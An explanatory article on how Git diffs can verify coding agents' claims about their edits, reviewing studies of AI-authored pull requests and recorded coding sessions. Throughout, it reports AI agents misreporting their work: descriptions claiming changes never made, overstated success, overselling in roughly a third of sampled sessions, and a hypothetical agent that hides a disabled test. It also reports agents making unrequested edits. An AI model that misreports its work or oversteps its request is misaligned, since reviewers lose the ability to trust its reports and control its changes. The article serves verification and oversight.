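# Checking coding agents' claims about code edits against file diffs

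## What a diff records and what agents claim about their edits

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands, usually because a person has asked for a fix or a feature. When the agent stops, it writes a short summary of its work, which may include phrases such as "only touched the parser", "behavior-preserving refactor" or "minimal change". Each of these is an edit claim, meaning a checkable statement by an agent about changes it made to code. Reviewers care whether these claims are true because they have less reason to study a change they believe is small and harmless.

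The easiest way to check an agent's claim about an edit is with a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a set of files. Unix systems have had a `diff` command since the 1970s. Most programmers now use the one in Git, a program that stores the successive versions of a project. More than 90% of developers report using Git, according to *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (Glodny, 2025). A diff is all the evidence a reviewer needs to check some claims, but only a starting point for others. The lines it lists also depend on which two versions and which files are compared, and on the method used to match lines.

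### Reading a diff

A repository is a project directory and its history, which Git stores in a subfolder. Each commit in that history is a snapshot of the project's files, with an author name, a timestamp, a message and a pointer to the commit it was based on. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a repository, which someone submits with a title and a description for others to review.

Suppose an agent finishes a task in a small Python project and leaves this report:

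> Refactored parse_port in config/parser.py. Behavior is unchanged, the change is minimal, and I only touched the parser.

Refactoring means restructuring code with the intention of leaving its behavior unchanged. The function `parse_port` takes a piece of text from a settings file and turns it into a port number, or returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when there is no text. The diff between the files before the agent's work and the files after it looks like this:

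```diff
--- a/config/parser.py
+++ b/config/parser.py
@@ -1,4 +1,2 @@
 def parse_port(s):
-    if s == "":
-        return None
-    return int(s)
+    return int(s) if s.strip() else None
```

The top two lines name the file, with `a/` for the old version and `b/` for the new one. The line beginning with `@@` opens a hunk, which the GNU diff manual describes as "one area where the files differ", shown with a few unchanged lines around it. The numbers `-1,4` and `+1,2` mean that the hunk covers four lines of the old file and two lines of the new one, both starting at line 1. A minus sign marks a deleted line, a plus sign an added line, and a leading space an unchanged one. Git normally prints three unchanged lines on each side of a change, but this hunk has only one in total because the function starts on the first line of the file and nothing follows it.

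A diff has no mark for a modified line. Git compares whole lines by default, so it shows the old `return int(s)` as deleted even though the new line starts with the same characters.

For longer diffs, reviewers often want only a count per file, which the option `--numstat` prints:

```
1       3       config/parser.py
```

Added lines come first and deleted lines second, so the entry means one line added and three deleted. For a binary file such as an image, Git prints two dashes instead of numbers, which shows only that the file differs.

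### Two saved states

According to Git's glossary, Git "does not store changes, but states". Glodny explains that Git keeps no record of how a file got from one snapshot to the next, and computes the difference when someone asks for it.

A diff therefore shows only net change. If an agent disables a failing test, runs the test suite, sees it pass, and then restores the test exactly, the final diff contains no trace of this. A claim in the agent's report that "I never modified the tests" would be false, but the diff wouldn't contradict it. Detecting this requires the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and the results it saw, or a series of snapshots saved during the work.

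A diff does not identify who made a change. The headers that Git prints above the hunks hold file names, permissions, similarity scores and identifiers for file contents, but no author. Commits do have an author field, but Git fills it from a setting on the machine, so an agent that works under a developer's account normally commits under the developer's name. If the developer also edited `config/parser.py` by hand in the same hour, or an automatic formatter ran when the file was saved, the diff will mix those changes with the agent's.

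The result also depends on the base version, the earlier of the two versions that a diff compares. Different forms of Git's diff command use different base versions. The index holds the changes that will go into the next commit, the working tree is the files currently on disk, and HEAD is the latest commit on the current branch. The Git manual describes the following comparisons.

| Command | Before side | After side |
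|---|---|---|
| `git diff` | index | working tree |
| `git diff --cached` | HEAD | index |
| `git diff HEAD` | HEAD | working tree |
| `git diff A B` or `git diff A..B` | commit A | commit B |
| `git diff A...B` | common ancestor of A and B | commit B |

If an agent stages its edits as it goes, a plain `git diff` will be empty at the end. If it commits halfway through the task, `git diff HEAD` will show only the second half, so a report of "one file changed" may look right when the agent changed five. A diff can also show changes the agent didn't make. Suppose the agent works on a branch while a colleague adds a function to the main branch. `git diff main agent-branch` compares the latest commits on the two branches, so the agent appears to have deleted the colleague's function. `git diff main...agent-branch` avoids this by comparing the agent's branch with the commit where the two branches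 diverged. According to the Git manual, even the dotted forms are "about comparing two endpoints, not ranges".

### Files and lines outside the comparison

A default diff covers only files that Git tracks, which in practice means files that someone has added to the repository. According to the Git manual, `git diff HEAD` shows what `git commit -a` would commit, and that command skips new files that nobody has added. So if an agent creates `tests/test_port.py` and does not add it, the file is missing from the diff. A reviewer who reads only the diff could then accept a false claim of "no new files" or reject a true claim of "added a test". Running `git add -N` on the new file registers it without staging its contents, after which `git diff` lists all its lines as additions.

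Ignored files are harder to notice. A project's `.gitignore` file lists name patterns for files that should stay out of the history, such as build output, downloaded libraries, and often a local file of passwords and settings. An agent can rewrite that entire settings file and an ordinary diff won't show it. `git status` lists untracked files, and with `--ignored` it also lists ignored ones, but neither listing shows which lines changed.

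Other omissions come from the command's options. If someone names a path, Git compares only that path. In an example from the Git page on how diffs are processed, a modified `junkfile` is missing from the list because the command named only `myfile`. Some options hide changes in spacing, changes to blank lines, or changes in which every line matches a given pattern. Hiding spacing changes is risky in Python, where indentation determines which statements belong to a condition or a loop. Moving a `return` four spaces to the left can change what a function does, and a diff that ignores spacing will not show the move.

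By default, a diff shows Git submodules (nested repositories) only as a pair of commit hashes, with no lines of code. Git can also be configured to use an external program for the comparison or to convert certain files to another form first. If the agent could edit that configuration on the machine where the diff runs, the reviewer should turn off both features with `--no-ext-diff` and `--no-textconv`, or run the diff from a clean copy elsewhere.

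### Renames and matched lines

Git does not record that a file moved. When one file has been deleted and another added, Git compares their contents and reports a rename if they are similar enough, by default at least 50%. In the output, `R86` means a rename with 86% similarity. Only identical files score 100, so a reader can test the claim "moved the file without changing it" by checking for `R100`.

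Below the similarity threshold, the same action looks much larger. If an agent moves a 100-line file to another folder and rewrites 60 of its lines, Git would probably show one file deleted and one created, with 100 lines removed and 100 added, instead of a rename with 60 removed and 60 added. Git may also pair the wrong files. If `docs/ext.txt` disappears while `docs/config/ext.txt` and `docs/ext.md` both appear, Git first looks for a file with the old name in a different folder and accepts it if it is similar enough, even when `docs/ext.md` is the closer match. Because Git infers renames, a report that describes the move differently from the diff may still be right.

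Git makes a similar inference inside each file. To build a diff, it looks for a common subsequence, a list of lines that occur in both versions in the same order, though other lines may come between them. It treats these lines as unchanged. If the old file has *n* lines, the new file has *m* and the common subsequence has *k*, the diff shows *n* − *k* deletions and *m* − *k* additions. For `parse_port`, *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and *k* is 1, so the diff shows three deletions and one addition.

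Any common subsequence of the old and new files yields a correct diff, in the sense that applying it to the old file produces the new one. Often there is more than one. In Glodny's smallest example, the old file contains `a` and then `b`, and the new file contains `b` and then `a`. A diff can keep `a` and show `b` as deleted and added, or keep `b` and show `a` as deleted and added. Both diffs are as short as possible, and the files alone don't determine which line moved.

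Git includes four algorithms for choosing a diff. Myers, the default, looks for the shortest diff but takes shortcuts on files with very many changes. The minimal option skips those shortcuts. Patience begins by matching lines that occur exactly once in each version, on the theory that a function's first line is a better guide to a file's structure than a closing brace. Histogram searches for a block of lines that the two versions share, preferring long blocks and blocks with rare lines, then splits both files there and repeats the search on either side. A recent edition of the Git manual notes that the choice of algorithm "may also change the output".

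*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) compares how two diff algorithms, Myers and Histogram, show an edit to a Java function that loads an icon. A programmer had added a check for a missing path at the top and swapped the order of two later branches, but the statement that looks up the image's address was the same in both versions. Myers, Git's default, matched several curly braces on either side of that statement, so it listed the statement as both deleted and added. Histogram used the statement as an anchor and left it unmarked. If an agent had made this edit and claimed that it left the lookup alone, Git's default output would have seemed to contradict the claim.

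Nugroho and colleagues compared the Myers and histogram diff algorithms on 14 Java projects and got different counts of changed lines in 1.7% to 8.2% of commits, depending on the project. They also inspected a sample of 377 changes by hand. For changes to code, they judged histogram's output better in 62.6% of files and Myers's in 16.9%. Glodny ran 163,974 file comparisons from the history of Git's source code and measured each result against the shortest possible diff. Histogram gave a longer diff in 1.73% of cases, patience in 1.56% and Myers in 1.54%, and these diffs exceeded the minimum by about 5% on average. These figures are lower partly because Glodny compared only the lengths of diffs, and two equally short diffs can still mark different lines.

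The ambiguity is rare in ordinary commits and usually small, but it grows when code moves. Glodny constructed a case in which moving one line from the top of a file to the bottom makes the histogram algorithm mark the entire rest of the file as changed. Comparing the same two versions in the opposite order shows only two changed lines. Both studies used the histories of established open-source projects, so they don't measure how often agents make edits of this kind.

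Additions minus deletions equals *m* − *n*, the difference in length between the two files, whichever diff algorithm is used. If an agent reports 12 lines added and 8 deleted, and a reviewer's diff shows 14 and 10, the net growth is four lines in both, and the agent may have used a different algorithm. If the reviewer's diff shows 14 and 8, the net growth is six lines, so a different algorithm cannot explain the discrepancy.

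### When "these files and lines, and no others" is settled

The strongest claim an agent can make about the location of its edits is that it changed the files and lines it lists and no others. A diff can settle this claim only if it compares the exact state of the files when the agent started, including the developer's uncommitted edits, with their state when it stopped. The last commit is often a poor substitute for the starting state because it leaves out uncommitted edits. A reviewer can instead copy the whole directory before the agent starts and compare the copy with the result. `git diff --no-index` compares two paths on disk, whether or not Git tracks their contents.

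The comparison must then run without filters on paths, spacing or file types, and no person, formatter or other agent can have written to the directory in the meantime. Checking a claim about what changed inside a binary file requires a tool for that file type. The comparison doesn't cover files elsewhere on the machine, rows in a database or packages that the agent installed outside the directory.

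Under these conditions, the file part of the claim is as reliable as a byte-by-byte comparison, because all four algorithms give an empty diff exactly when the two files are identical. The line part needs slightly more careful wording. The diff shows that deleting the lines marked as removed and inserting those marked as added turns the old file into the new one, but when code has moved, a different set of lines may produce the same result. The `parse_port` diff doesn't have this ambiguity, because the old and new versions share only the `def` line and every algorithm must mark the same four lines.

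### The five claims in the parse_port report

The two sentences of the agent's report contain at least five claims of different kinds, and some of the words do double duty.

| Kind of claim | Words in the report | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "in config/parser.py", "I only touched the parser" | The edited lines are in this file and in no other |
| Content | "Refactored parse_port" | The edit restructures the code of this function |
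| Behavior | "Refactored", "Behavior is unchanged" | Old and new versions give the same results on every permitted input |
| Necessity | "the change is minimal" | The task needed every part of the edit |
| Effect on other code | "I only touched the parser" | Code elsewhere that relies on the function is unaffected |

The diff confirms the location claim, since the file that the agent named differs and, provided that the comparison met the conditions above, no other file does. It also confirms the content claim as far as what text was rewritten. Three lines of the function's body have become one, while the name and the parameter are unchanged. A diff can likewise be used to check the renaming in "renamed the variable" and the removal in "removed the unused import", but whether the import was unused depends on the rest of the program.

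"Refactored" is partly a claim about the code's content and partly a claim about its behavior, and the diff supports only the claim about content. The diff shows that the old test, `s == ""`, has been replaced by one that uses `s.strip()` to remove surrounding spaces before checking whether anything is left. The two versions may therefore treat some strings differently, such as one made up entirely of spaces, and someone has to run both versions or reason through them to find out.

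The necessity claim compares the edit with other edits the agent could have made. The diff marks only four lines, but even a short edit can include a part that the task did not require. The diff does not contain the task or show whether the work would still succeed without that part.

If an agent says "I only touched the parser" and means that it edited no other file, the diff confirms the claim. But a colleague whose code calls `parse_port` is more likely to read it as an assurance that nothing changes for them. The diff lists only files whose text changed, so the file containing that call does not appear in it.

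## Pull request descriptions compared with their diffs

Public pull requests include both an agent's description and the diff it describes, so researchers can use them to check large numbers of edit claims. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) did this for 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

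The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*) found agents' work by searching GitHub for traces such as branch names that begin with `codex/` or a line that credits Claude as co-author, so agent work without such traces is missing. Gong and colleagues started from 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). They kept those that were no longer open, came from projects with an MIT or Apache 2.0 license, and covered the six most common kinds of task.

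All of these pull requests date from between December 24, 2024 and July 30, 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026). The agents have since been replaced, so the rates below describe products from the first half of 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.4, which is newer than anything in the dataset, was due to be removed from Codex on August 31, 2026 for users signed in with ChatGPT. Copilot's agent has been renamed and can now work without opening a pull request, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

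### How the score works

Gong and colleagues did not read all 23,247 descriptions. They calculated a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each pull request, with low values meaning a poor match between description and code:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope signal reflects whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type signal reflects whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the changed files. The task-type signal reflects whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". Gong and colleagues gave file type the largest weight because they considered it the most concrete evidence. They flagged every pull request with a score below 0.61.

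Suppose a description reads "Fix the port parser and add tests for blank input", but the diff changes only `config/parser.py`. The length is reasonable and the wording suits a bug fix, so let the scope and task-type signals both be 1. No test file changed, so let the file-type signal be 0. Then *s* = 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.60, which flags the pull request.

The description narrowly fails, and would have passed with a threshold of 0.60. Gong and colleagues chose 0.61 because it worked best on 600 pull requests that two of them had labeled by hand. When they repeated the choice on different parts of that sample, the threshold averaged 0.606, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The ranking of the agents stayed the same at thresholds from 0.55 to 0.65, though the number of flagged requests may have changed.

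The weights also determine which faults can trigger a flag on their own. If the scope signal is 0 and the other two are perfect, *s* is 0.70, so a description that is far too short for its diff can still pass. A false statement about the code's behavior can pass too, because none of the three signals depends on what the changed code does. For example, a false claim that the code "rejects port numbers above 65535" would lose no points if the diff touched the right kind of file.

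### What the score flagged

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To see how such descriptions went wrong, Gong and colleagues read 974 pull requests, the 600 labeled ones and 374 more that the score had flagged. In 432 of them, the description matched the code only partly or not at all. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted a list of eight kinds of mismatch, and two annotators revised the list and sorted the 432 cases by hand.

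In 45.4% of these cases, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, which Gong and colleagues call phantom changes. Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or generic text. The other five kinds account for the remaining 13.8%.

These are shares of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues read, many of which the score had picked out. The score is most sensitive to a claimed file type that is missing from the diff, so it probably finds phantom changes more easily than omissions. The mix of mismatches also depends on the task. For pull requests labeled as refactoring, omissions were the most common mismatch, at 40.5%, so a change described as "refactored" may contain more than the refactoring. The score flagged 3.5% of refactoring pull requests, compared with 1.0% of those for tests or documentation.

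The differences between agents are larger, as the following figures from Gong and colleagues show. "Accepted" means that the change was merged into the project's main code.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted when flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
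| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Copilot opened 12% of the pull requests but accounts for 58% of the flagged ones. Claude Code's rate is based on two cases, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 3.3%, so its place in the ranking is very uncertain.

Copilot's high rate may come partly from when it opened pull requests. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, a documentation page, explains that when someone assigns a task to Copilot's agent, it immediately opens a pull request with an empty commit and only then starts on the code. If the run fails or the user loses interest, the pull request is left with a description of planned work and an empty diff. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty, and then to look for leftover markers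 such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". They also advise users to verify that the agent has committed its changes.

Their paper does not count the empty requests, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the 8.7% those requests explain. The score treats an abandoned request with a false description the same as a request that changes 400 lines of code and falsely claims to add tests. The second is much more dangerous, since the abandoned request has no code to approve and is unlikely to mislead a reviewer.

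Some Copilot descriptions may also have been accurate when written but become wrong after a reviewer asked for changes. On July 30, 2025, the last day covered by the dataset, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) that the agent would now revise a pull request's title and description as it addressed feedback.

### How many mismatches the score misses

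Gong and colleagues tested the score on 600 hand-labeled pull requests. The two annotators sorted the requests into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement). Gong and colleagues counted only the misaligned requests as true cases. The score's precision, the share of flagged requests that were misaligned, was 0.742. Its recall, the share of misaligned requests that it flagged, was 0.548. These rates correspond to the score catching 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions and wrongly flagging 8 others.

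The score flags 1.7% of pull requests, but the true rate of misaligned descriptions is probably higher. If 74.2% of the 406 flagged requests (about 301) are truly misaligned, and these make up 54.8% of all misaligned descriptions, the total would be about 550, or 2.4% of pull requests.

The correction assumes that the 600 labeled requests resemble the full set, but they overrepresent low scores. Gong and colleagues spread the sample across score ranges, as well as across agents and tasks, and about 5% of it fell below the threshold, compared with 1.7% of all the requests. This makes recall look better than it would be in the full set, so 2.4% is probably too low. A second estimate uses the unflagged requests. Of the 569 in the labeled sample, 19 were misaligned. The same proportion of the 22,841 unflagged requests in the full set would add about 760 cases and bring the total to 4.6%. This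 figure is probably too high, because the sample of unflagged requests also overrepresents low scores. Both estimates rest on a few dozen labeled cases, and neither includes partially aligned descriptions.

Gong and colleagues also tuned the threshold on the sample they used to measure precision and recall, which inflates both. They acknowledge that this weakens any claim about absolute rates. The ranking of agents is less affected, although it holds only if the score misses a similar share of cases for each agent.

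### Why acceptance doesn't measure trust

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues suggest that mismatches between descriptions and diffs are "associated with reviewer trust", but they state that their data cannot establish cause.

Much of the gap comes from Copilot, which had only 8 of its 234 flagged requests accepted. For the other four agents combined, the table's figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged requests and 82% for the rest. The difference is not statistically significant for Cursor, Devin or Claude Code individually. If many of Copilot's flagged requests were empty, maintainers closed them because there was nothing to merge, regardless of the description. Flagged requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments on average than the others (0.42 reviews against 0.74), which fits abandoned work better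 than a dispute over a false description.

To check for other explanations, Gong and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that held constant the number of changed lines and files, the type of task and the agent. The link between mismatches and acceptance remained. But the model did not include the repository, and Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests wait for a decision. Rejection rates also differ between repositories, and by more for agents' requests than for people's. Agents might do worse work in the projects that seldom accept it. The model left out code quality too. An agent that misunderstands a task can easily produce both a poor change and a poor description of it, and a reviewer who rejects the change may never notice the description.

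Acceptance of a pull request is a weak sign of a reviewer's judgment. Russo reports that in the larger set from which Gong and colleagues drew their sample, 57.7% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. Only 39.7% of all pull requests in the set drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's. Pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent, and that developer may also merge them.

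The merge times also call for caution. Accepted requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge if they were flagged, compared with 16.0 if they were not. But the breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 accepted flagged requests, and those 112 average about 34 hours. If both figures are right, the other three were extremely slow and account for much of the difference. Within Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, flagged requests merged faster than the rest, though the samples are tiny.

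### Similar wording and true claims

Two other studies from January 2026 used the same dataset and found more favorable results. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions with diffs for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have related content. Similarity is usually between 0 and 1. With CodeBERT, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 against their diffs, and people's averaged 0.93. With GraphCodeBERT, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78. A simpler measure that only counts shared words gave 0.12 and 0.10.

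Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits. This doesn't contradict the findings of Gong and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different pull requests. Ogenrwot and Businge left out requests that were never merged, which made up 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged, including all but 8 of Copilot's. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out agents' requests with no patch text, which would exclude the empty ones.

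The high average is also hard to interpret because the study did not score the descriptions against the wrong diffs. Even the lowest CodeBERT score among the 24,014 agent descriptions was 0.72. If mismatched pairs also scored around 0.9, the average would mostly reflect that both texts are about programming.

Ogenrwot and Businge removed the plus and minus signs from the diffs, along with the file names and hunk headers, before measuring similarity. As a result, a diff that adds a check for a missing file becomes the same text as a diff that deletes that check. The description "added a check for a missing file" would get the same score against both, although it is true of only the first.

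In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) measured how closely each pull request's description matched its commit messages. The median similarity was 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people. They did not compare descriptions with diffs directly. An agent usually writes both the description and the commit messages, so if it claims nonexistent tests in both, the two will still agree.

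To compare commit messages with the code itself, Pham and Ghaleb had a small model write a new message from the diff and measured its similarity to the real one. Agents scored higher than people on this measure, with a median of 0.72 against 0.68. This is closer to a check against the code, but it depends on how accurately the small model describes the diff, and a message can resemble the generated one while getting a detail wrong. Pham and Ghaleb note that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

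Gong and colleagues tested the idea directly by using an embedding model to find mismatches. On the 600 labeled pull requests, it caught 33 of the 42 misaligned descriptions, a recall of 0.786, but it flagged about 400 requests, so its precision was only 0.083. Its F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.150, compared with 0.630 for the researchers' own score. Flagging all 600 requests would have given an F1 of 0.131. On the full dataset, the embedding model flagged 60% of the pull requests.

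That result covers one small model and one way of setting the cutoff, so a better embedding model might do somewhat better. The difficulty would remain, though, because the truth of a claim often depends on a single word or symbol, and changing it barely affects the overall similarity of two texts.

### Invented content in commit messages

*Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives an example of how small such an error can be. A model wrote a commit message for a change to Nomad, a program for running software across many machines. The message has the right project but describes a fix for "protocol version 3", while the changed code contains the condition `ProtocolVersion < 3`, which applies to versions below 3.

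Liu and colleagues collected messages for 268 code changes from three models they had trained for the task. Two annotators compared the messages with the diffs and found invented or contradictory content in 14.2% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, 19.5% from CCT5 and 21.6% from Llama3.1-8B. Most of these messages conflicted with the code, as the Nomad one does.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether automatic measures could pick out the inaccurate messages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best embedding measure of similarity between message and diff scored 0.62. They appear to have used the raw similarity values. If so, the messages with invented content were, surprisingly, slightly more similar to the diff than the accurate ones, possibly because a message that names many things from the code has more chances to get one wrong. Combining similarity with other signals, including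 how confident the models were in their wording, raised the score to 0.75, which would still leave a reviewer with many errors to find by hand.

These rates are far above the 1.7% that Gong and colleagues report, but the two can't be compared directly. Liu and colleagues read every sampled message, which catches errors that a formula based on length and file types would miss. They also tested three small models that were much weaker than a current coding agent and saw only a fragment of the changed code. They excluded commercial models because of the cost, and warn that their results may not carry over to newer models.

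Even after careful reading, the annotators marked 5.6% of CCT5's messages, 15.3% of Qwen's and 16.4% of Llama's as "unsure", because judging them would have required facts about the project that the diff did not contain.

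## Work reports from real coding sessions

A public pull request shows what an agent wrote and what it changed, but usually not the commands it ran, the test output or how its user reacted. Recorded sessions can contain all of these, so researchers can use them to check a work report (the agent's account of what it did and established) against the agent's trajectory up to that point.

Much of this research uses SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions come from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits. By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, about 69% of them with Claude Code. The developers chose to publish their logs, so the dataset covers early adopters working on public code.

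Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits. A commit's diff can therefore differ a lot from the edits an agent described.

### Reports that developers objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to its work. They took 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

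GPT-5.4 also labeled each episode with one or more of seven kinds of problem. Two of the seven directly concern claims about edits.

Inaccurate self-reporting, found in 22.58% of episodes, means the agent wrongly describes the current state of its work. It may claim a success that didn't happen, report an action it never took or overstate how much it covered. Predictions that turn out wrong don't count. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then sent back a database error about a missing column.

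In self-initiated overreach, found in 10.20% of episodes, the agent does something the developer didn't request and the developer objects. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted landscape throughout. Comparing the diff with the request reveals such an edit. The agent's report may still be accurate, and in this case the agent stated which setting it had changed.

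These percentages are shares of episodes, not of sessions or reports. They also leave out false reports that developers didn't challenge and extra edits they didn't notice. Tang and colleagues point out that some problems are undercounted more than others, because people complain about overreach more readily than about small bugs they can fix themselves.

From February 2025 to April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of misalignment episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise in share was not statistically significant within code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting is more common (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors), became more numerous over the period, which could explain part of the trend.

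Missing diffs also limited the study. In 35.68% of the episodes that GPT-5.4 discarded (about 4,900), an agent was accused of not doing something, but its edits might have been missing from the log. Saving a diff with each session would have settled many of these cases.

### Claims that agents admitted were wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' claims in 1,221 of the episodes labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or goes beyond what the agent's records support. They kept only the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims.

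The researchers could classify 339 of the 395 claims. For the other 56, the records didn't show the relevant state of the work. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757 across eleven subtypes. The subtypes form four categories, and a claim can belong to more than one.

| Category | Claims | Share | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | How much of the task it had finished, or whether the result works |
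| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | A count, a past action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The cause of a problem, or how a tool behaves |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Which source, object or version its evidence or work belongs to |

This sample can't show how often agents make unfaithful claims, because Yang and colleagues selected all 339 claims in it for being wrong. The shares may also be skewed, since the sample contains only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong statement about an obscure file, so the 69.3% may partly reflect which errors users find.

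Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In case r6748, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, not to the branch in the contributor's fork that the pull request tracked.

After a challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). These times leave out the gaps before users replied, so they don't measure how much human attention the problem took.

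### How often a report contains an unfaithful claim

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions to estimate how often work reports contain unfaithful claims. They took one report from each session where possible and removed those that were out of scope or couldn't be judged, leaving 435. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

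A claim also counted as unfaithful if it asserted more than the agent had established, even if it later proved true, so this figure is not the share of reports that contain a falsehood. The lack of a test alone was not enough to label a claim unfaithful.

Other features of the design could shift the result in different directions. Yang and colleagues kept reports with unresolved claims in the total, so the count may miss some unfaithful claims. They took one report from each session, so any single report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Sessions in which a developer gave up and committed nothing may have left no log. Yang and colleagues describe 37.24% as a result for the sampled reports, not as an estimate for the whole dataset.

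*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce, reports a similar figure. Transluce used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to judge 4,788 SWE-chat sessions for "overselling", which is when an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence supports. The model found overselling in 34.7% of the sessions. It rated 1.8% as severe, meaning that the agent's conduct was flagrant or that the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

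The two results are close partly by luck. Transluce counted a session if any of the agent's messages oversold the work, including commit messages and pull request descriptions, which should raise the rate compared with checking one report per session. But it excluded cases where the agent couldn't easily have given an accurate account, which should lower the rate. Both figures describe SWE-chat users, so they provide little independent evidence about anyone else. In 3,627 of Transluce's own coding sessions, the rate was only 5.7%. Transluce doesn't establish why, but its staff may use different models, set different tasks or write different instructions.

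Transluce's rates also vary by model, from 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, but those two rates come from 37 and 46 sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, which supplied most of the data, had a rate of 34.5%. Transluce warns against comparing the models, because developers chose them for different tasks. All the models in the breakdown are older than the one that judged them.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. For example, a single unmentioned edit outside the parser makes the claim "I only touched the parser" false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched the final messages of SWE-chat sessions with logs of the agents' actions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

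That number overstates the problem. The actions include every file the agent read and every command it ran, most of which a reader doesn't need to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also matched each claim to at most one action, so "updated seven components" could account for only one of seven edits. And they compared the agent's last message, which may describe only its latest task, with the log of the whole session. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that a reader can't use a report as a list of what the agent changed.

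### What a diff would have shown

Yang and colleagues compared claims with whole trajectories, but they describe their cases in enough detail to work out what a diff would have contributed. Case numbers beginning with *r* refer to claims that agents admitted were wrong, and those beginning with *n* refer to the random sample.

Some errors are visible in the changed code. In r4162, an agent created four todo files but reported that pending todos had risen from 6 to 14. A diff would have listed four new files, which doesn't fit an increase of eight.

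In r7024, an agent reported adding a tooltip (a note that appears when the user points at something) in seven places, including a button in a chart. It had added an import, a line that makes code from another file available, to the chart's file, but had not put the tooltip on the button. A reviewer who only counted changed files would have missed the error because the chart's file had changed. Reading the added lines would have exposed it. The agent had just created the tooltip component, so any use of it had to appear in an added line, and no added line put it on the button.

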